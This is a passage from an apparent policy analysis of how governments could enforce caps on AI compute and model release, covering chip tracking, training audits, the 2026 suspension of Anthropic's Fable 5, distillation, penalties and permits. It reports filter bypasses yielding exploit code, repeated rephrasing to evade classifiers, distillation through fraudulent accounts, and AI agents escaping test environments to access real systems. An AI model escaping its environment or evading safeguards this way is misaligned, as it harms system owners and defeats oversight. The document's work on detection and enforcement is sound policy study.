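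A narrow supply chain also does little to control resale. The American cases involve chips that left the factory lawfully and disappeared later. Wartime American price officials had the same problem with car dealers. Tracking would therefore have to continue after production, through every change of owner, and cover repair and scrapping.

Timing a chip's replies to a server in a known place could help track the chip. The server sends a message, and the chip replies with a code that only its secret key can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within four milliseconds means a round trip of at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip that passed this test with a server in Singapore could not be in China.

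A slow answer proves much less, since ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The main security problem is that anyone who extracted the chip's key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. They suggest adding a second processor to chips that lack the function, but this would have to happen before those chips disappear.

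A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check. The law would have to treat a long gap in responses as a reason for a prompt visit, because otherwise a smuggler could just disconnect the chip. Location signals also don't show who is using a chip remotely. A server in Malaysia could pass every check while training a model for a company in Beijing.

### Checking what known chips are doing

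Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure nobody uses them for forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a form of accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few to have carried out a violation.

Compliance is harder to prove under a lower limit. At the 40 per cent of full speed assumed in the previous section, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To show that it had not completed such a run in that month, the operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of those hours. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for only about 4 per cent.

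Verification gets harder over longer periods, because an operator can spread a forbidden run across many months. In a year the same site has 87.6 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 operations needs less than 1 per cent of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to verify more than 99 per cent of the register. A regulator could count every unverified hour as training, much as the sulphur dioxide programme penalized missing readings, but even honest operators would often fall short of 99 per cent.

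Inspectors can verify entries in the register by repeating some of the training they describe. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, loads the earlier one with the declared data and code, and repeats the steps between them. The result should match the later copy, apart from small rounding differences.

Inspectors need to repeat only a sample of the recorded work. If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors check n at random, the probability that they miss every false entry is (1 − f)^n. With 1 per cent false and 300 checks, that is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The checks have to be unpredictable, and the operator must commit to its records before learning which entries inspectors will choose.

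Repeating the work requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak them. They say this would be hard to arrange between rival governments. It is easier under a domestic law, because a national regulator could run the data centre, although companies would still worry about theft.

Outside measurements are less intrusive. A meter on the power supply can show whether chips registered as idle are working hard. It is much worse at distinguishing kinds of work, especially if the operator is trying to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can learn what the measurements look like when the site does a known job.

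More ambitious designs put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it can connect to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of this design in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitored sites as unfinished.

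Several imperfect checks may be good enough together. Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Koopmanschap and Barten include in their comparison. If three independent checks each miss 30 per cent of violations, together they miss 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent. But the checks are not independent if one decision, such as a government expelling the inspectors, defeats them all.

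When inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch them off and prove they stay off. This needs no new technology, and it works best if governments first gather the chips into a few monitored sites. But it would also stop all harmless work on those chips, so governments would be reluctant to use it until they suspected something serious.

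### Searching for undeclared chips

If governments could track every new chip, they would need to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Public information already reveals who owns many of those. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) treats one million H100-equivalents as about 5 per cent of the total.

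Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The figures are rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had added about a million H100-equivalents to its count of other owners, roughly as many as might stay unaccounted for.

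Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for the largest sites, so a government that searched more widely would find more.

Large data centres are visible mainly because they have to get rid of heat. The next table shows how the visible signs change with a site's size, and how long each site would take to complete two training runs at the speed assumed above.

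| H100s on site | Power | Cooling equipment | Days for 10^24 FLOP | Days for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.9 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | 29 | 290 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 | 2,900 |

A thousand H100s together do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the strictest proposed training limit, 10^24 operations, in about 29 days, and 10^25 in less than ten months. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size. A violator would need a site large enough to see easily only if the limit were much looser.

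A data centre with 10,000 H100s can have a floor area of only around 2,000 square metres, which makes its row of cooling towers conspicuous. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. But 3 per cent of a million buildings is still 30,000, so inspectors would need other evidence before visiting a site.

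The dividing line of 10 MW rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are far too few to show where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of.

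Electricity records can help find hidden data centres where the utility cooperates. AI data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 1 MW data centre's load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold store. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

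All these methods work less well against an owner who is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. In 29 days, a site with 10,000 could reach 10^25 FLOP and one with 100,000 could reach 10^26.

People may be a better source than images. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and point to strong precedents for them. A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might report it. But small sites employ fewer people, and informants take a much greater risk if their government is hiding the site.

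The longer a government waits to start tracking AI chips, the easier it is for people to hide them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone supplied Google with AI chips, called TPUs, that had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If that growth continues, a government that waits another year before tracking new chips will have roughly two and a half times as much untracked compute to investigate.

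### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need one large site to train a large model. Chips that train a model together usually exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, several sites each work on a copy of the model and combine their changes less often. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only a few thousand chips apiece could together carry out a large training run this way.

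Sites training a model together need much less bandwidth if they combine their changes less often. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If every site sent a full set of changes after each ten-second step, each would need a connection of 160 gigabits a second. Sending them every 500 steps would reduce the average to about a third of a gigabit a second, which an ordinary business line can handle. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

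Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if splitting the work between them lost no output, or 36 days if it lost a fifth. A law that applied only to sites with 10,000 chips would cover none of them. Counting linked sites together, as the November export rule does, would formally bring them under the law, but an inspector would still have to discover the links, and the sites may belong to different companies in different countries.

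Spreading the work over more sites gives inspectors more chances to catch a violator. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of discovery and the discoveries are independent, the chance that inspectors find at least one of ten sites is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. One discovery might lead to the rest through shared staff, suppliers or payments. A violator might still prefer to split the work, because the risk would be much higher for a single site of 10,000 chips that satellites could easily recognize.

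Distributed training is another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since the number of missing chips is the same whether they sit in one warehouse or ten. By this measure, smuggling is already a serious problem. A violator would need only 290 H100s to complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and the median estimate of smuggled compute in China would be enough for more than 2,000 such runs at once.

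Even a complete register of AI chips would leave out other hardware that can do some of the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis, but James reports that Chinese buyers are already repurposing gaming chips for AI. Gaming chips are much less convenient for training large models, but people buy them in shops, where officials would struggle to track them.

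## Limiting the release and use of models

A government that can't find every chip can still limit what people do with finished models. It can require approval before a developer releases a model, restrict who may use it, or limit how much they use it and for what. Powerful models usually run in data centres and customers reach them over the internet, so a developer can cut customers off within hours, as the US government made Anthropic do in June 2026.

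### June and July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized compulsory licensing.

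On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everybody.

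Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have worried about what else the technique could make Fable do. But if the tests are right, the order removed a model because of an ability that people could easily get from other models.

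Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive's standard would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make filters that are impossible to bypass. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set by statute.

The legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia but applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the head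 of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government more access to future models before their release.

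Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the limited launch was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government cleared the model for general release on 8 July.

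### Licensing without a published rule

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one would. In *The Many Open Questions*, published that October in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) again described them this way and asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

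The description fits OpenAI's case well, because the company had a finished model that it wanted to sell and waited for permission. Anthropic's case was closer to a product recall, since the government acted against one company after the release. But that action made later requests harder to refuse, because every developer had seen the government shut down a rival's best product in an afternoon.

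Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read it, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined to give key documents to a non-profit group, although the two had reached an agreement after a lawsuit.

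There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to look weaker on them. That case doesn't extend to the threshold, the time limit or the grounds for refusal. If those are secret, developers can't build models to meet the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

Secrecy also matters because early access is worth money. The 20 approved companies could use GPT-5.6 for 12 days before the government cleared it for everyone else. This head start gave them a small scarcity rent, and officials had a say in who received it. Conner imagines a president who gives a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholds it from the other's. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

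Few of the critics object to review itself. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that checking models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments already review other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Conner would let the government restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the restriction and the courts could review it. He suggests that Congress might also have the power to overturn it.

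### Models kept inside the company

Lactantius wrote that Roman merchants kept their goods off the market. A merchant who hid cloth earned nothing from it until he sold it, but a developer barred from selling a model can still use it to write code, design experiments and help train its successor. These may be the most valuable uses to a company racing to build better AI.

A ban on releasing new models could speed up research at first. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example could no longer serve customers and moved all of that compute into research, research's share of its compute would rise from 64 to 83 per cent, an increase of almost a third. A real company would keep selling its older models, so the shift would be smaller. Later, the ban would probably slow research, because the company would lose some of the income that pays for its chips.

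Outsiders know little about unreleased models beyond what developers choose to publish. In December, Kaplan released capability scores in which an internal Anthropic model led Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, by more than Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most existing rules apply when a developer releases or sells a model, as the next table shows.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on internal use |
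|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, as ordered in June 2026 | Before release to trusted partners | No limit |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use by any foreign national | Barred foreign staff, but not American staff |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Large developers must assess the risks and send the state summaries |
| EU AI Act | When a developer puts a model on the European market | Largely exempts purely internal use |

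Only the Commerce Department's letter stopped anyone inside a company from using a model, and it restricted use by nationality rather than by task. An American engineer could lawfully have used Mythos 5 to design the next model, while a Canadian colleague could not have used it to fix a bug. The department also restored access for foreign staff before it did so for the public.

California's law comes closest to addressing the danger, because it requires developers to assess the risk of a model evading human control while the developer itself is using it. But it requires reports and does not limit use. It also does not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 because, according to McCandlish, they fell below its compute threshold.

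Recent accidents have made internal use a more pressing concern. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A ban on selling a model does not prevent harm that the model causes while its developer is testing it. After a panel discussion of such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that voluntary reports from companies were not enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use their own models.

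Lawmakers could apply the approval rule earlier, when a developer first uses a model for its own research. Anthropic has announced a short voluntary wait before such use. Compliance would be harder to check than with a public release, because the evidence of internal use consists of the company's own computer logs and what its employees know. A regulator would need the kind of access that inspectors need to verify training.

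### Limits on users and purposes

After approving a release, a regulator may still want to keep the model away from certain people or certain tasks. Restricting who can use a model can be hard. The June letter restricted access for foreign nationals, but the seller had no way to recognize them, so the restriction became a ban on all users. Limits on users work better when the developer starts with a short list of organizations it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but this leaves most people with a legitimate use without access.

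Developers limit what models are used for mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the main model when a request or answer looks dangerous. A classifier can't detect what the user intends, because a request to find the flaws in a piece of software may come in exactly the same words from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and admits that this frustrated users.

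Dangerous requests are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others. It blocks 990 dangerous requests and nearly a million harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand is dangerous, which is too few for the developer to treat every blocked user as a suspect.

Someone whose request fails can also try again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63 per cent of the time. The attempts aren't independent, and a developer who sees one account fail dozens of times can close it. Anthropic keeps the records of Fable's users for 30 days partly for this purpose, and OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity its classifiers flag. Such monitoring only works if the developer can tell that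 the same person made all the attempts.

A limit on volume has the same weakness. If each account may use a million tokens a day, a person with 50 accounts can use 50 million.

### Resold accounts and copied abilities

Accounts are easier to share than ration coupons, because a grocer could pass on a sugar coupon only once, while any number of people can use one account if they know the password. A reseller can open accounts where the service is legal and sell access to people who are barred from it. Front companies do the same with chips, but an account reseller doesn't have to ship anything or deceive customs officers.

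Some buyers want a model's answers as training data. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs, which gives it some of the same abilities. This is cheap compared with inventing the methods. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of its three versions, at $30 per million tokens of output. At that price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $30,000, plus a little for the questions.

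In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers allegedly reached Claude partly through commercial services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own analysis of technical traces such as internet addresses, and Anthropic competes with the firms it named.

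If the figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a limit on each account would have caught little unless it was low enough to annoy paying customers. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as thousands of users asking similar questions at the same hours. They can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, since that reasoning is especially useful for training another model.

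A developer that copies a model by distillation still needs a good pretrained model to start from and enough compute to train it further, and the copy is usually worse than the original on subjects that the questions did not cover. It is hard to say how much the Chinese developers gained from distillation, partly because they also do strong research of their own. But distillation requires answers from the original model, so a ban on release prevents it far more reliably than limits on users do.

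### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. People can copy the weights, run them on their own machines, and remove the model's refusals with a little more training. They don't need an account, and the developer has no record of what they ask. If the Commerce Department had sent its June letter about an open-weight model, the developer could have taken down its own copy, but that would have had almost no effect on the model's use.

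A government that wants to control an open-weight model has to act before publication or limit something other than the model file. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because serving a large model to many users takes a lot of hardware, although a small group with a few servers could still run it for itself. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. An American approval rule also has no force in China, where the best of these models come from.

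Several measurements suggest how soon open-weight models match the models that a release cap would cover. Using scores from general benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months for cybersecurity, the ability that prompted the American controls.

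These figures give a rough limit on what one country can achieve by restricting its own closed models. If the country keeps a hacking ability from the public for a year, and foreign developers publish models with the same ability after seven months, the last five months of the restriction mostly affect people who obey the law.

However, the restriction might delay followers by more than the measured lag. Raschka counts from the public release of closed models, so the figure leaves out the time when only the developer could use a model. Followers who depend on distillation would also fall further behind if the leaders stopped releasing models. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary work. All three effects are hard to measure, and the first two would become visible only after a long restriction.

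### Using the delay

If dangerous abilities will spread within months anyway, governments might do better to prepare for them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend more on changes in habits and organizations than on raw capability. They therefore want to reform institutions. For cyberattacks, resilience would include repairing software faster and keeping hospitals working when their computers fail.

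Fixing software has a large practical advantage over a release cap, which protects a hospital only until somebody gets around it. Fixed software protects the hospital against American and Chinese models alike, whether the attacker rents, steals or downloads them, and the hospital doesn't have to know which model the attacker used.

Supporters of a cap can reply that resilience takes time to build and that a delay provides that time. American price control in the Second World War provided time in much the same way. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it, and defenders often need the restricted model to do so. Suppose that utilities need five months to find and repair their worst flaws with a new model's help, and that an open-weight equivalent appears after seven months. If the utilities get the model at once, they finish two months before the equivalent appears. If the government withholds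 the model from everybody for the first three months, they finish one month after the equivalent appears.

Trump's executive order took some account of this. It called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Ten days later the Commerce Department's letter cut off the organizations that were using Mythos 5 for defence, and they waited two weeks for the first exemptions. OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 likewise kept the model from most cyber defenders as well as from attackers. A staged release that begins with defenders avoids this mistake, but someone still has to decide who qualifies as a defender.

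Resilience is harder to build against some other dangers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, so a delay of a few months helps much less against a disease. It also isn't clear what hospitals or banks could do to prepare in case AI escaped human control.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. If AI's effects arrive as gradually as they expect, institutions will have years to adapt, and a short delay in releasing each model will matter fairly little. If automated research moves much faster, a cap on release would be the wrong kind of cap, even if delay seems more valuable, because developers would be using the unreleased models themselves.

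## Penalties, incentives and who is bound

A developer that secretly trains a forbidden model, or puts one to work on its own research, may gain months on its rivals. Let g be the value of that gain, p the chance that the authorities catch and punish the developer, and F the penalty. Breaking the law loses money on average if

p × F > g

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this condition to Indian data-protection law. In its example, obeying the law costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that disobeys has a 15 per cent chance of being punished for a breach, which would mean a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in reputational losses. Disobeying therefore costs 525 million on average, more than five times the cost of obeying. With penalties this large, even a 3 per cent chance of punishment would make disobeying more expensive than obeying,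 so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

Not every violation that inspectors detect leads to a penalty. If they discover half of all violations, can prove half of those, and win 80 per cent of the resulting cases, only one violation in five is penalised. To deter violations, the penalty then has to be more than five times the gain. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on liability, scales up penalties in the same way when fault is hard to prove, but notes that the law and a firm's solvency limit how much the firm can be made to pay. If only one violation in fifty led to a penalty, deterring a violation that gained a company $1 billion would take a penalty of over $50 billion, which few companies could pay.

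Larger violations are usually easier to detect, which makes them easier to deter. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor whose chance of being caught rises with the amount of text it collects from another company's model. If detection is reliable, a moderate fine can stop the copying altogether. Suppose collecting a million answers is worth $10 million to the copier and carries a 10 per cent chance of punishment, while collecting 16 million is worth $100 million and carries an 80 per cent chance. A fine of just over $125 million deters both. The paper also finds that such penalties leave users worse off. An American fine would do little to deter a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

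### Penalties too harsh to use

Raising a fine costs a government much less than hiring inspectors, but the chance of conviction often falls as the penalty rises. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief's life, which the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury". A lower chance of conviction can outweigh a harsher penalty. A penalty of 10 imposed on half of all offenders averages 5 per offender, while a penalty of 100 imposed on only one in fifty averages 2.

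The history of Diocletian's death penalty supports only part of this argument. If Lactantius meant executions when he wrote of bloodshed, some officials did enforce the penalty, and without trial records nobody can tell how many others ignored violations. But customers who had colluded in an overcharge also faced death, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. An AI law that punished junior engineers as severely as the directors who gave the orders would discourage the people most likely to know about a violation from reporting it.

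The edict also set the same penalty for overcharging by one denarius as for overcharging by a thousand, so a seller who had already broken the law had no reason to limit the offence. The American sulphur dioxide programme charged violators for each excess ton. A compute law could similarly set a penalty for each FLOP above the limit, so that a developer who had slightly exceeded it would still have a reason to stop.

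### What a European fine would cost

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. These fines enforce the AI Act's existing duties, but lawmakers could use the same scale for a cap on AI compute or use.

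Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to figures in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales. If one violation in five leads to a penalty, the expected fine per violation is about $0.4 billion, or roughly two days of sales.

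Even this overstates the fine for a fast-growing company, because the Act bases fines on turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue had been the same in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $170 million, and the expected fine $34 million.

A lead over rivals could easily be worth more. Suppose a company with $68 billion in annual sales breaks a rule to release a model early, and this raises its sales by 10 per cent for one quarter. That is a modest assumption, given that Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47 per cent since the previous quarter. The company would sell an extra $1.7 billion and gain $0.85 billion if half of that remained after costs. The table compares three sanctions with that gain. Its last row assumes that Europe provides a fifth of the company's sales and that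 half of the lost revenue would have remained after costs.

| Sanction | Cost if punished | Expected cost at 1 in 5 | Expected cost at 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine on sales of $5.6 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Maximum EU fine on sales of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | $0.41 billion | $1.02 billion |
| A year's exclusion from Europe | $6.8 billion | $1.36 billion | $3.4 billion |

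If the chance of punishment were one in five, only exclusion from the market would deter this company. Exclusion would also cut off European customers who had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to order it, as English juries hesitated to convict thieves who faced hanging.

A government could instead ban a violator from buying chips. The world's compute tripled in 2025. If a company's rivals tripled theirs in a year while it bought no chips, its compute relative to theirs would fall to a third of what it had been. The company would lose the lead it had gained by cheating, but its existing customers could keep using its models. The ban would work only if the violator couldn't get chips on the black market.

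None of these sanctions helps if the forbidden model does irreversible harm before anyone discovers it. A company that expected its lead to be decisive might also ignore any fine. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, so that companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability is not enough on its own (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

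Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting to accidents. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If honest reports lead to large fines, other companies may report less. A law can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than the accident.

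### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

In the example, the maximum European fine on $68 billion of sales would be enough to deter a violation if the chance of punishment rose from one in five to one in two. Reports from employees could account for much of that increase. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. With only 20 people, it is 18 per cent.

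*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting people who report violations. Member states would ban retaliation, void any contract that forbids such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The paper notes that the EU AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

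They are more cautious about paying informants, because governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries. That is much less of a problem within one country. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a fine of $2 billion, that would be $200 million to $600 million, enough to compensate an engineer for losing a very well-paid career. But a share of the fine also rewards informants for waiting until the violation grows. With AI, where an early warning matters most, a fixed payment for prompt reports would be safer.

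### Permits and the people who profit from them

Permits can reward a company for staying below a cap, since it can sell the ones it does not need. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the FLOP that companies use for inference, mainly to make AI more efficient. Companies could save spare allowances for later or sell them, which the paper suggests could earn money for young companies. The paper distinguishes cap-and-trade from a credit scheme, in which each company earns credits by beating a baseline but nothing limits the total.

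Permit trading suits pollution better than dangerous AI training. Total emissions stay the same when one power station buys permits from nine others, but a developer that buys the permits of nine others can combine ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP into one of 10^26 and perhaps create an ability that none of the smaller runs would have produced. A trading scheme for compute therefore also needs a limit on what one company can do with the permits it buys.

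Governments must also decide who gets the scarcity rent. In the market from the first section, a cap of 30 units creates a rent of 1,200. If the government gave away permits in proportion to the compute each company owned at the end of 2025, the five largest cloud companies would receive 71 per cent of them and collect 852 of the 1,200. An auction would give the rent to the government instead, but a government that came to depend on the revenue might be tempted to sell more permits than was safe.

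The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, favours auctioning permits. Its July 2026 proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how countries would cap their total production of compute and robots, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper likens this to a tax on capital combined with a universal income. It would be harder for companies to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before building anything. However, a small group would still own the compute and robots, and everybody else would share only the permit revenue.

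### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan for AI legislation regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small, specialized models that businesses are building.

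Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $68 billion, but half of revenue for one with $100 million. Amodei's main proposals, however, apply to companies that build frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would be exempt if lawmakers defined the frontier sensibly. Sacks's objection applies better to a new company that wants to catch up with Anthropic.

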